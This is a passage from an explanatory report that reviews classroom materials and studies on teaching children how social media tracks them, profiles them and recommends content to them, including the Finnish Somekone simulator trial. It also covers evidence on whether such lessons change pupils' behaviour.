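| 10 | Name the social media they use, suggest what these platforms track, and write down the pros and cons of recommendations |
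| 10 | Match ten platforms to five models, based on friends, followers, interests, groups or an algorithm |
| 15 | Watch a 13-minute Wall Street Journal film about TikTok |
| 5 | Discuss the film and return to their pros and cons |
| 5 | Discuss something they did because of social media, and where else they meet recommendations |

The film is the strongest part of the lesson. In it, journalists set up dozens of automated accounts, gave each one interests and had them watch videos without liking anything. TikTok worked out their interests from how long they spent on each video. Pupils see that a pause like Ella's is enough to change a feed. The film dates from 2021, so some details of the app will have changed.

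The matching exercise seems less useful. According to the lesson, most platforms mix several of the five models and keep changing them. Yet the lesson's stated goal is for pupils to be able to describe the models, so a pupil could pass without understanding that an app measures how long she pauses. The sample answers also list addiction, anxiety and depression among the risks of recommendations, with no indication that researchers disagree about the evidence.

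A class with 15 spare minutes can try Somekone, a simulated image-sharing app from the University of Eastern Finland that shows on a map which pupils have similar interests. The plan also suggests an optional activity outside the lesson, in which pupils watch their own feeds for a while and note how much comes from friends, from advertisers or from the platform's guesses about them.

Nečasová records nine pilot tests of the lesson but publishes no results from them. The material had reached its eighth version by January 2025, so it has evidently been improved over time, but a teacher can't tell from this whether pupils achieve the learning outcomes stated in the plan.

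### Spotting persuasive design in familiar apps

A simulated feed usually has a plain screen, but real apps also influence people through buttons, notifications and streaks. Pupils can study these features without special software because they already know the apps.

A lesson by Macario and Longworth for YR Media, an American youth media organisation, starts with a small change to Instagram. The plus button for posting used to be at the bottom of the screen, but Instagram moved it and put buttons for Reels (short videos) and shopping there instead. Pupils discuss whether the plus button is now easier to reach and what the new layout encourages people to do. A likely answer is that Instagram wanted people to watch and buy more, even if they posted less. Pupils then propose their own change to an app, explain its purpose, and present it to classmates for criticism.

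The example works because the change is small. Few people would call moving a button manipulation, but pupils can see that somebody chose its position, probably for a reason. Instagram later removed the shopping button and moved the plus sign back to the bottom of the screen, so a class could also discuss what the company might have learned between the two changes.

Pupils can't check their interpretations because they can't see the company's tests, so they don't know whether the new layout made anyone buy more. If the teacher accepts every suspicious explanation, pupils may learn to assume that every button is meant to manipulate them. One remedy is to have them count something, such as how many presses it takes to accept tracking in an app and how many to refuse it. Two groups can check each other's counts, and the experiments on deceptive design suggest that extra steps change what people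 choose, although a count doesn't show what the designer intended.

No published evaluation of this lesson seems to exist. Recognising a trick in class is also easier than resisting it later, because the teacher has told pupils to look for one.

### Redesigning a system around the people it affects

Pupils in the YR Media lesson change one feature, while those using *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019) reconsider what a whole system is for. Payne wrote the materials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for pupils aged roughly 10 to 14. The activities take about 13 hours altogether, and most need no computer.

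The course uses a sandwich exercise to introduce its main idea, that an algorithm reflects the opinions of whoever wrote it. An algorithm here means a set of steps that turns ingredients into a result. Pupils write instructions for making the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich, compare them with a partner's, and then replace "best" with another word. Most say "tastiest", but someone who included clearing up was also aiming for tidiness, and someone who cut the bread into shapes was aiming for fun.

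Next, pupils list the stakeholders, meaning the people who care about the result, and what each one wants. They enter these in a grid called an ethical matrix, with stakeholders down the side and values along the top. A small version for the sandwich might look like this:

| | Tasty | Healthy | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | ✓ | | |
| Parent | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dentist | | ✓ | |

If children fill in only their own row, they easily choose taste. Each row they add makes the choice harder. The teacher can then ask whether it was fair to decide before considering the others.

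The class applies the same method to YouTube. Pupils spend half an hour finding the site's AI systems, such as those that choose adverts and recommend videos, and working out what each one predicts and from what data. They then fill in a matrix for the recommender system, whose stakeholders might include viewers, parents, video makers, advertisers and the company. Next, they choose a new goal for the system and draw on paper a version of YouTube with features that support that goal. A group that cared most about sleep might remove autoplay after nine o'clock. This redesign takes about four hours.

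In the last half-hour, pupils read a shortened newspaper article about changes YouTube was considering to its children's content during an FTC investigation. They discuss which stakeholders had the most influence and whether features like autoplay should exist at all. This is one of the few times in these lessons when pupils consider that a regulator might change an app for everyone.

The course is less open-minded when it covers companies. One aim is for pupils to tell a system's "true" goal from the advertised one. In the example given, YouTube's recommendations exist to make a profit, although the company presents them as entertainment. The recommendations can serve both purposes, since YouTube makes money partly by entertaining people. Pupils may also already know the expected answer. Anderson reports in *MIT developed a course to teach tweens about the ethics of AI* that when Payne asked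 a summer class what the recommendations were for, one child replied, "To get us to see more ads".

Researchers piloted the curriculum during a statewide science and technology week in Massachusetts in 2019, according to MIT News. Payne (2020), in *Can my algorithm be my opinion?*, reports that pupils in a pilot first saw AI as an objective tool and later saw that it could be both objective and subjective. They also named more stakeholders and designed systems around what those people valued. DiPaola, Payne and Breazeal later presented the YouTube activity separately in *Decoding Design Agendas*. All this concerns recognising influence rather than resisting it, since a good design on paper doesn't show that the pupil who made it uses YouTube any differently.

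Everyday AI's *Youtube Redesign Activity* asks pupils to redesign the recommendations in 15 minutes, a sixteenth of the time. A class could probably come up with some good features in that time, but not consider at length what parents, video makers and advertisers would think of them. A school that adopts the short version shouldn't expect the results that Payne reported for the full course.

Pupils can also redesign the software their school makes them use. In a project described by OeAD, Austria's agency for education and internationalisation, pupils at three secondary schools in Vienna and Lower Austria examine their current learning platforms, then develop prototypes of a better one. This helps to fill a gap in the official frameworks. It also gives pupils a more realistic audience than YouTube, because a head teacher might look at their designs before renewing a platform's licence.

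### Acting together

Netta Iivari, a professor of information systems at the University of Oulu in Finland, wants pupils to develop "transformative agency", which means that they believe they can solve problems they care about and commit to trying. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Promoting young people's agency in the age of AI* describes this approach, drawing on a seminar that Iivari gave.

Pupils begin by carrying a stone in their pocket for a week and imagining that it is a magic tool. They note where they would use it and which problems it could solve. This is meant to bring out what bothers them, which might include bullying, racism or the effects of AI. They then try out technologies, including chatbots and a simulated social media platform. They also carry out small algorithm audits, which usually means giving a system a series of similar inputs and comparing the outputs. Some train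 a tiny language model on *Alice in Wonderland* and see how limited it is.

Groups then design something to tackle their chosen problem. They consider who else has a stake in it and whether their solution would cause new problems. They make an advert for their design and an "anti-advert" about the harm it could do, which is good practice in questioning their own idea. Finally, they may perform a play or produce campaign material to win over the rest of the school. The full set of activities can take ten weeks or more, but a teacher can choose just a few.

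This method comes closest to organised resistance, but pupils may choose to resist something other than tracking. A group that chooses bullying could spend the whole project designing a chatbot to help victims without asking where the victims' messages would go. The activities also involve commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so a school would have to decide which accounts pupils use and what they may type. Iivari's seminar described the methods but reported no measured results, so it offers no evidence that pupils keep campaigning after the project ends or that they change anything.

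Writing to someone in power would take much less time. A class could write to its head teacher about an app the school uses, or to a member of parliament about autoplay. None of the materials described here includes time for such a letter.

### How much time goes to resistance?

Pupils can resist tracking and influence in at least six ways. The table shows how much time each gets in the Paderborn, Raspberry Pi, Czech, YR Media, MIT and Oulu materials, according to their published descriptions.

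| Form of resistance | What a pupil might do | Time in the materials |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Turn off an app's access to her location | Part of the closing discussion in the Paderborn unit on location |
| Refusal | Decide not to install an app, or press "refuse" | Possibly part of the same discussion |
| Changed habits | Notice what the feed offers and stop watching some of it | No class time; the Czech plan suggests observing one's own feed |
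| Data rights request | Ask a company for a copy of her data, or ask it to delete the data | None |
| Complaint | Write to the company, and then to the data protection regulator | None |
| Campaigning | Try to change a rule at school, in a company or in law | One of many activities in the Oulu projects |

Most of the lesson time in these materials goes to recognising tracking and influence. The longest activity aimed at change is MIT's four-hour redesign, which isn't in the table because it leaves YouTube itself unchanged. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO's AI competency framework* found a similar balance when it compared the Foundation's earlier AI lessons with UNESCO's three levels. Most of the learning objectives belonged under "understand" and the fewest under "create". The Foundation considers this normal for introductory lessons, which is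 reasonable, but many pupils will never get more than these.

Some of the restraint is deliberate. Höper and Schulte end their unit by discussing possible actions because they think telling pupils how to behave would limit their agency. This is a good reason not to make a class delete TikTok, but a weaker reason to leave out how a data request works. Teachers can show pupils how to use a right without obliging them to use it, just as schools explain how to vote without telling anyone whom to vote for.

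Data requests and complaints also depend less on a company's goodwill than settings do, because they are backed by law, at least in the European Union and Britain. Companies there normally have a month to answer a request, which suits a unit like the Paderborn one on films, which typically lasts three to four weeks. A teacher could send a request about her own account in the first lesson, so that no pupil has to reveal anything, and read the reply with the class at the end of the unit. If the company doesn't answer in time, the class can write a real complaint.

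## What did Finnish pupils learn from a simulated social media platform?

Researchers at the University of Eastern Finland made Somekone, a simulated social media app, for a four-hour course. The Czech lesson plan offers the same app as a 15-minute extra. In spring 2024 the researchers taught their course to 12 classes and tested the pupils before and after. Afterwards, three times as many pupils could describe in detail what a platform records about its users. Far fewer could explain how the platform uses those records to choose pictures or to keep people watching.

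The course is part of Generation AI, a Finnish research project. According to Forskning.fi's *Generation AI*, the project covers how AI works and how people can use it to discriminate, polarise and break trust. Researchers, programmers and teachers design the lessons together. They had already taught the same classes some AI basics in spring 2023.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How AI shapes your feed* summarises a seminar in autumn 2025 at which two of the researchers explained their teaching model. Pupils begin by discussing the platforms they use and how they think these work, so the teacher learns which folk theories the class holds. Next they experiment with the tool, and then the teacher guides them in analysing the data it has collected from their clicks. In the last phase they discuss how social media affects society and, unusually for such a course, write letters to decision-makers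 about how it could serve children better.

### Profiling a stranger from ten clues

The course starts with a detective game. *Enhancing Understanding of Data Traces and Profiling Among K–9 Students* (Kahila, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. As a warm-up, the teacher tells the class that someone has bought flip-flops, sunscreen and a swimsuit online. Pupils predict what this person will do next, perhaps buy a beach towel or go to the beach. Then they consider whether the items might have been a present, which would make the prediction wrong.

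Pupils play the game in pairs, with each pair sharing a phone or laptop. The teacher shows ten clues about an invented person on the class screen, one at a time, and six of the clues bring up a new question on the pairs' devices.

| Clue | What the person did | New question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listened to a track on Spotify | How old is the person? |
| 2 | Engaged with an Instagram picture in which someone had tagged them | What is the family like? |
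| 3 | Added a picture to a Snapchat story | Where does the person live? |
| 4 | Watched a TikTok video and engaged with it | What are the person's interests? |
| 9 | Reacted to local news with an emoji | What does the reaction suggest? |
| 10 | Regularly visited four places at different times of the week | What is the person's daily routine? |

The clues in between include a Google search, a video that five friends recommended, and an advert where the person stopped scrolling, as Ella did at the ponies. Pairs can change an earlier answer whenever a new clue helps. At the end, the teacher puts all the profiles on the screen and reveals the correct one.

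One group of eighth-graders worked out the person's town, neighbourhood and street address. They also noticed that the person was interested in skateboarding, planned to get a moped licence, and was angry at the city for closing a skate ramp.

Altogether 163 pupils in 11 classes took part. About 62 per cent of their answers were detailed profiles that drew on many clues, and only 5 per cent were inadequate. Pupils did much worse on the app's questions about their reasoning. In 11 per cent of the answers, the pair gave a well-argued account of what they were sure and unsure about, and in 3 per cent they explained well what further data would improve the profile.

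Kahila and colleagues conclude that children had little or no difficulty recognising data traces. But the teacher had put the traces on the screen, whereas pupils using a real app would have to notice them for themselves. The researchers also didn't compare these answers with any earlier test, so their figures show what pupils could do with clues and a partner, not what they learned from the game.

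The game may make profiling look more reliable than it is. Most pairs stated their guesses as facts, although the teacher had stressed that conclusions from data are educated guesses. All ten clues fit one consistent character, whereas a real log might include cartoons that the user's little brother watched. A teacher could correct this by adding a misleading clue, such as a present for someone else.

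Pupils in the game also profile a person as a detective would, by imagining what sort of boy likes skateboards. Software instead compares the records of large numbers of users, which is hard to act out with ten clues about one person.

### A feed with its workings on show

Somekone, roughly "social media machine" in Finnish, lets a class watch software track its users. *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation* (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) explains it using the example of two pupils, Jarmo and Anna. Jarmo scrolls on his phone through an endless feed of pictures that looks much like Instagram. He can like a picture, react with an emoji, comment, share it or follow whoever posted it. Anna connects her phone to his and sees what the software records about him, including how long he looks at each picture and when he does nothing.

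Anna's phone also uses these records to calculate an engagement score for each picture. A picture of a microphone scores 10 out of 10 because Jarmo shares it with his friends, comments on it, follows its creator and reacts with heart-shaped eyes. In another example, a picture scores 3 out of 10 when a user looks at it for 7.1 seconds and presses "like". Pupils can change one action at a time to find out how much it affects the score.

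Anna can then switch to Jarmo's profile, a word cloud in which the largest words are the topics that held his attention, here music and art. She can also look at the pictures Somekone will show him next, with a reason for each. One is a photograph of a mixing desk, chosen because it matches his interest in music and he hasn't seen it recently.

Somekone picks other pictures for Jarmo based on what his classmates did. It may show him a picture that pupils with similar profiles engaged with, or one that often appeals to the same people as a picture he has already liked. It also picks some pictures at random. The teacher's screen shows each pupil as a circle filled with favourite pictures. The software compares the pupils' profiles using cosine similarity and moves the circles of pupils with similar profiles closer together.

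*An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students* (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2025; "XAI" means explainable AI) describes two further features. A heat map shows all the pictures in the system, coloured by how likely a particular pupil is to see each one. Pupils can also change how the recommender works, for instance by switching off personalisation or adding random pictures, and watch the map change. This prepares them for settings on real platforms, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those criteria.

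The heat map makes it easy to see a filter bubble, a feed that contains only what matches a user's existing interests. At the seminar, Matti Tedre said that if two people's feeds never overlap, "we don't even share the same reality". That fairly describes two very different heat maps, but it's less certain for real feeds, since reordering posts on Facebook and Instagram hardly changed users' political attitudes.

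Somekone also leaves out much of what makes profiling worrying. It builds its profiles almost entirely from topics, so it can infer that Ella likes ponies but wouldn't label her as lonely. It doesn't record location or guess anyone's age.

Pope and colleagues also recognise a risk that pupils may mistake the simplified system for an accurate picture of real social media and so acquire a new folk theory. For example, Somekone gives one main reason for each recommendation, and a pupil might wrongly conclude that Instagram could always do the same.

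### Keeping pupils' own data out of it

Nearly all the pupils in the game study used social media at least once a week, but a teacher could not reasonably ask them to open their real accounts in class. Somekone avoids this problem by keeping its records in the classroom. The pupils' devices send data directly to the teacher's laptop, which deletes it when the session ends. Only the app and the pictures come from outside the classroom.

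Pupils can't upload their own photographs either. The app's 727 pictures come from the image library Pixabay. Two classes of eighth-graders chose and labelled them, and two researchers then checked the collection.

It is harder to protect pupils from one another, because the class screen displays everyone's profile. Vartiainen and colleagues therefore told pupils to use nicknames, share nothing sensitive and browse as if they were someone else. These precautions are sensible, but browsing as someone else makes it harder for pupils to judge how accurate their profiles are, which the teacher also asked them to do. A boy who pretends to love horses can check whether the software inferred that interest, but not whether it could infer his real ones.

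The Raspberry Pi Foundation reports that friendship groups often show up on the class screen during simulated browsing, because pupils who sit together engage with the same pictures. A teacher could use this as an example of inferred data, because nobody typed in who their friends were. It also shows how a profile can be misread, since two pupils may appear similar only because they were looking at each other's phones.

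The team can save an anonymised copy of the log for research before the laptop deletes it. They did this in the 2024 course, with consent from the pupils and their guardians, and used the logs to profile the 209 pupils, sorting them into three groups by how they had used the app. One group did little except browse, another constantly liked, shared, followed and commented, and the third was choosier and mostly left comments. Pope and colleagues don't report whether any group learned more. That would be useful to know, because a pupil who only browses gives her partner much less to study.

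### What changed between the two tests

The 209 pupils were aged 11 to 15, and 129 were in the fifth grade. Vartiainen and colleagues describe the other 80 as eighth-graders in nearly all of their paper, but list them as seventh-graders in the table of participants. Each class had two workshops of up to two hours, one for the game and one for Somekone. After using Somekone, pupils listened to a presentation on the effects of commercial tracking and then wrote their letters.

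Before the course, pupils rated 11 statements about their own understanding on a five-point scale. They also answered three open questions about Jarmo, who now appeared as a regular Instagram user: how Instagram finds out what he is like, how other users' activities affect what it recommends to him, and how it gets him to spend more and more time there. They took the test again about a week after the second workshop.

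The table gives the share of pupils whose answers reached the highest level on each question.

| Highest level of answer | All, before | All, after | Fifth grade | Older pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes many data traces | 9.8% | 30.9% | 6.0% → 26.4% | 16.7% → 38.6% |
| Explains recommendations by similarity between users | 2.7% | 16.2% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 3.0% → 28.6% |
| Gives an advanced account of engagement | 0.5% | 9.4% | 0% → 7.4% | 1.5% → 12.9% |

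(The paper's appendix swaps the figures for the last two questions. The table follows the main text, which fits the descriptions of the answers much better.)

Pupils improved most at describing data traces. Before the course, three quarters gave a vague answer or named one or two traces, such as the videos Jarmo watches. Afterwards, one of the older pupils mentioned how long he looks at certain pictures, what he googles and what he buys online. Viewing time is worth learning about because many children in the LSE study were surprised that services record how long someone spends on a page.

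It was probably also the easiest thing to learn, because Anna's view in Somekone lists much of the answer. The course seems to have done little for the weakest pupils. The share who described no data traces was 15.3 per cent before the course and 16.2 per cent after.

The question about other users was harder. Before the course, 57.4 per cent of pupils left it blank, wrote that they didn't know, or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Afterwards, 35.6 per cent did. Some of these pupils understood part of the system. One fifth-grader wrote that Instagram remembers the car pictures Jarmo has watched and recommends more of them, which is true but doesn't involve other users.

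One of the best answers came from an older pupil, who explained that Instagram might show Jarmo dogs "because other people who like cats have also liked dogs", which describes collaborative filtering. The pupil then added that a fan of ice hockey gets football too because both are sports. Collaborative filtering doesn't require information about what the two have in common, so even this pupil had partly mixed up two methods.

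The number of pupils who could explain similarity rose from 2 to 20 in the older group but only from 3 to 11 among the fifth-graders, who outnumbered the older pupils by nearly two to one. A school with time for only one lesson at age 11 might therefore do better to concentrate on data traces and return to recommendations later.

Engagement was the hardest subject. The number of pupils with an advanced answer rose from 1 to 18. These pupils mentioned, for example, strong emotions, provocation or the behaviour of similar users. One older pupil wrote that Instagram can also show Jarmo content he hates so that he will comment on it. This answer fits the heavy weight that Twitter's published code gave to replies.

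But the number who gave the simpler explanation, that Instagram uses data about Jarmo to choose what he will like, fell from 17 to 12. The share of pupils who gave either kind of answer, connecting engagement with data or similar mechanisms, rose only from about 10 to 16 per cent. The most common answer before and after was that Instagram shows Jarmo things he likes, with no explanation of how it identifies them.

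The simulator may be part of the reason. Pupils can see an engagement score in Somekone, but no company earns money when the score goes up. The teacher explained the commercial side in a presentation, and pupils may remember what they tried out better than what they heard.

### Confidence and knowledge

Pupils' ratings of their own understanding rose more than their written explanations improved. The share who agreed that they understood how social media collects information about users rose from 65 to 91 per cent. The average rating for this statement rose by about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.63), which is usually considered a medium effect. The share who agreed that platforms try to maximise the time people spend on them rose from 65 to 87 per cent (d = 0.54). Ratings improved on all 11 statements, and the change was statistically significant on nine.

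After the course, 80 per cent of pupils said they knew how content recommendation works, up from 52 per cent, but only 16 per cent could explain it by the similarity between users. Comparing these figures is a slightly unfair test of overconfidence, because a pupil who knows that looking at car pictures brings more of them knows something about how recommendation works, and may reasonably have agreed with the statement.

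The statement about other people's influence offers a closer comparison. Afterwards, 73 per cent of pupils said they were aware that other users' actions affect their recommendations, and 64 per cent wrote an answer that at least recognised some such effect. So pupils judged fairly well whether others influence their feeds, but were much weaker on how. A teacher who only asks a class "Do you understand?" will probably not notice the difference.

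### How much of the improvement came from the lessons?

Like the Paderborn researchers, Vartiainen and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot rule out that the first test made pupils think more about Instagram. But that alone seems unlikely to have tripled the number of detailed answers about data traces within a few weeks, so the lessons probably caused much of the increase.

It is much less clear which part of the lessons worked. Pupils played the game, used Somekone, discussed it in pairs and listened to a teacher, and any of these could have taught them the list of data traces. To find out whether a school needs the simulator, researchers would have to compare a lesson that uses it with, for example, the same lesson on paper. The separate study of the game doesn't help, because it seems to describe the first workshop of the same course, with mostly the same pupils.

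The figures also compare slightly different groups. Of the 209 pupils, 183 took the first test and 191 the second, so some took only one. The paper's statistical test for the written answers checks whether pupils' earlier and later answers were related, not whether the answers improved. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that chance can't easily explain any of the three rises in the table, but could explain the smaller rise, from 10 to 16 per cent, in answers that connected engagement with data.

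The test closely matched the course. The researchers wrote some of the statements to cover the concepts they were teaching, and Instagram looks much like Somekone. A question about a music app or a school's dropout scores would have better tested whether pupils could apply the ideas elsewhere.

An ordinary school might also get weaker results. The researcher who led the workshops was an experienced primary teacher and knew the pupils from the year before. Most Finnish teachers have neither that researcher's knowledge of recommender systems nor a research team to help when a phone won't connect.

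The previous year's lessons also make the results harder to interpret, because they may have prepared pupils to learn faster or left them less to learn. A year after being taught the basics of AI, more than half of these pupils could say nothing relevant about other users' influence on a feed. General lessons about AI evidently don't teach pupils how their feeds work unless someone explains the connection.

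The questions didn't cover what pupils did afterwards, such as whether they changed a setting or spent less time on an app. The course is meant to strengthen data agency, but the ratings measured how capable pupils felt, and the open questions measured what they could explain.

### Six months later

The researchers tested pupils again six months after the lessons. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's account of the seminar, the improvements had generally lasted, particularly for data traces. This is encouraging, since pupils could easily forget a four-hour course in that time. But the account gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how much pupils had forgotten or how many took the last test. Without a comparison group, the researchers also can't rule out that pupils learned some of this elsewhere.

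Somekone has since become easier to use outside the research project. It runs in a web browser on phones, tablets and laptops. The team recommends at most 30 users at a time so the class screen stays readable. Teachers can control it through a simple guided menu and pause every pupil's feed at once when they want to explain something, though pupils reportedly dislike the pauses. Faktabaari, a Finnish fact-checking organisation, included a chapter on teaching with the Generation AI apps in its 2025 guide for teachers.

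By autumn 2025 Somekone was free to use in Finnish, English, German and French, but its teaching materials existed only in Finnish. A teacher in England could use the app with a class immediately, but would have to write the lesson, including the discussion of why a company would want the engagement score to rise.

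## Does understanding lead pupils to act differently?

The Finnish course helped pupils explain more about a feed, but its tests didn't measure what pupils did on their phones afterwards. Most curricula are based on the assumption that understanding leads to action. For a lesson to benefit Ella, five things usually have to happen in order.

| Link | What it would mean for Ella | How it can fail |
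|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She learns that the video app records her pauses | She remembers the words but not what they mean |
| Recognition | On the bus, she notices that ponies keep coming because she stopped for one | She is absorbed in the video |
| Motivation | She minds, and wants a different feed | She likes ponies |
| Action | She finds a control and uses it | She can't find it, or using it would cut her off from friends |
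| Protection | The app shows her something else, or holds less data about her | The app infers the same thing from other data |

Modest losses at each link leave few pupils at the end. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 pupils learn the material and 60 per cent of those remaining continue at each later link. Then 48 recognise the influence when it happens, 29 want to do something, 17 do it and 10 benefit. Pupils can sometimes skip a link, but a lesson could still do well in a classroom test and protect few pupils.

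### Privacy habits after Google's lessons

Be Internet Awesome is a free curriculum that Google developed for children aged 8 to 12. Its five lessons cover careful sharing, fakes, passwords, kindness and asking adults for help. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers at the University of New Hampshire tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigned schools rather than individual pupils. The final analysis compared seven American schools that taught the lessons with seven that did not. It covered 1,072 pupils in grades 4 to 6, who answered a second questionnaire 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons ended.

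Pupils who had the lessons had about twice the odds of knowing what "digital footprint" and "catfishing" (pretending to be someone else online) mean, a small to medium effect of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. They also felt slightly more confident about handling unkind or upsetting things online, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. But they were no more likely to say that they checked privacy settings, kept their posts private or thought about who might see them.

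The trial could have missed a small change, because many of these children weren't posting anything yet and two of the comparison schools taught other online-safety lessons. Its privacy questions were also about what other people can see, so pupils may have become warier of companies without the researchers noticing. However, none of the five lessons seems to be mainly about tracking by companies.

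ISTE (2026), an American education technology organisation, has since reviewed Be Internet Awesome for usability and fit with its own standards. A school could not learn from such a review whether the lessons change what children do.

"Privacy" may be too vague to teach. Finkelhor, Jones and Mitchell (2021), in *Teaching privacy*, argue that teachers struggle to give children clear, agreed messages about it because the concept is abstract and its norms keep changing. More specific training has done better with adults. In a Dutch experiment, people who learned how to protect themselves from online tracking rejected more cookies two weeks later, and two months later they were still doing more to block trackers. Trying to frighten people had less effect. These results may not carry over to feeds, though, because people rarely have to make an immediate decision there, as they do with a cookie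 banner.

### Knowing that an advert is an advert

Researchers have studied advertising literacy, the ability to recognise and judge adverts, for much longer than they have studied feeds. In 2006 Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reviewed research on food advertising and found no good evidence that it affects teenagers less than young children, although teenagers understand adverts far better. A year later, Victoria Mallinckrodt and Dick Mizerski published an experiment with nearly 300 Australian children aged five to eight, some of whom played an online game that advertised Froot Loops. Knowing that the game was advertising did not make players less likely to prefer the cereal.

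In 2011, the communication researcher Esther Rozendaal and colleagues proposed that children may know about advertising but fail to recall that knowledge while watching an advert, because adverts for children occupy their attention with fun and emotion. They therefore distinguished between having the knowledge and using it in the moment. They also suggested teaching children to be generally sceptical of advertising, since this takes less effort than working out what an advertiser is doing.

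This problem is probably worse in a feed, where a new video can arrive every few seconds and most aren't adverts. Older pupils are susceptible too. *The centrality of food in Norwegian adolescents' life* describes teenagers who feared that targeted marketing would affect what they ate, and notes that young people remain susceptible even when they notice how eye-catching it is. The study relied on interviews and photographs, so it can't show how much the marketing changed their diets.

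Rozendaal's explanation implies that pupils should practise recognising influence while something is competing for their attention. In most lessons, the teacher instead stops the video and asks what is going on. A project at Erasmus University Rotterdam (2022) set out to test, through observation and experiments, what leads 10- to 14-year-olds to share less information and protect their privacy. According to its plan, children this age still find it hard to regulate their online behaviour on their own but are mentally able to learn how.

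### Questioning a chatbot

Pupils' behaviour is easier to observe with chatbots, because researchers can count how often pupils accept a bad answer. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong. Pupils followed the wrong advice 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Those who read it also ignored correct advice more often, so they had become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

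A French workshop had better results, perhaps because pupils practised instead of only reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended the two-hour workshop with 40 pupils at the same school who did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt.

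Two days later, pupils in both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67 per cent in the other group. They asked a follow-up question after 59 per cent of the incomplete prompts they accepted, compared with 28 per cent in the other group (d = 0.80, a large effect). Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3.

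School timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability before it began. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. Current chatbots handle vague prompts better, which may make this skill less useful.

The French study also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires. Pupils' ratings of their trust in ChatGPT, its usefulness and their familiarity with it were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01), as were their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking (r = 0.04). The ratings that rose in the Finnish course may therefore be weak evidence of what those pupils would do. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which adults with higher AI literacy overestimated their own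 performance with ChatGPT more than others did.

A lesson can also make people warier of asking AI risky questions without putting them off safer ones. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a trial with 592 Australian adults without a university education, testing a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, willingness to ask riskier questions averaged 2.4 among those who saw the animation and 3.1 in the control group. Willingness to ask low-risk questions did not differ. The trial measured only people's intentions, so it doesn't show whether they went on to ask ChatGPT different questions.

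Neither school study tested whether pupils became more careful about what they tell a chatbot. Clerc and colleagues told pupils not to enter personal information and, to protect their privacy, did not collect the conversations. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) cites a review which found that most trials of generative AI in schools were small, short and concentrated on science and technology. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned pupils to lessons about recommender systems and then recorded what they did in their own feeds.

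### Are people who know less about AI keener to use it?

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who understand AI less tend to be more willing to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Ratings were on average 0.05 points lower for each extra correct answer, or about half a point for ten (a correlation of roughly −0.23).

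Tully and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how AI works are keener to use it because it seems more magical to them. In a sample of 1,006 American adults, those who scored lower on the test were more likely to see AI as magical and to prefer it to a human for various tasks. But people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotions or a sense of humour.

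None of these studies tested the effect of teaching, so they don't show that teaching a pupil about AI would make her use it less. Students who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as how well they write. A pupil who uses AI less may still use it carelessly, for example if she writes all her own essays but tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce. The more important point for schools may be Tully and colleagues' suggestion that companies could benefit from aiming AI products at people who know little about AI, a group that includes many children.

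### Appealing to teenagers' wish for independence

Most teenagers find it hard to give up something instantly rewarding, even if they know it harms them in the long term, and they dislike being told what to do (*Climate change and youth development*). A lesson that lists the harms of social media and then recommends using it less faces both problems.

In 2019 Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa tried to use this dislike of adult control in an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*. American eighth-graders read an exposé of how food companies manipulate people into eating junk food. UT News' *Teens' Appetite for Rebellion Can Counter Their Appetite for Junk Food* reports that they then did an activity called "Make It True", writing or drawing on food adverts, graffiti style, to make them honest. A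 comparison group had ordinary lessons about healthy eating.

The researchers tracked what pupils bought in the school cafeteria over the next three months. Boys who had read the exposé bought 31 per cent fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks than boys in the comparison group. Girls showed no comparable difference. Purchases are much better evidence than questionnaire answers, so this is probably the strongest sign that exposing manipulation can change what teenagers do.

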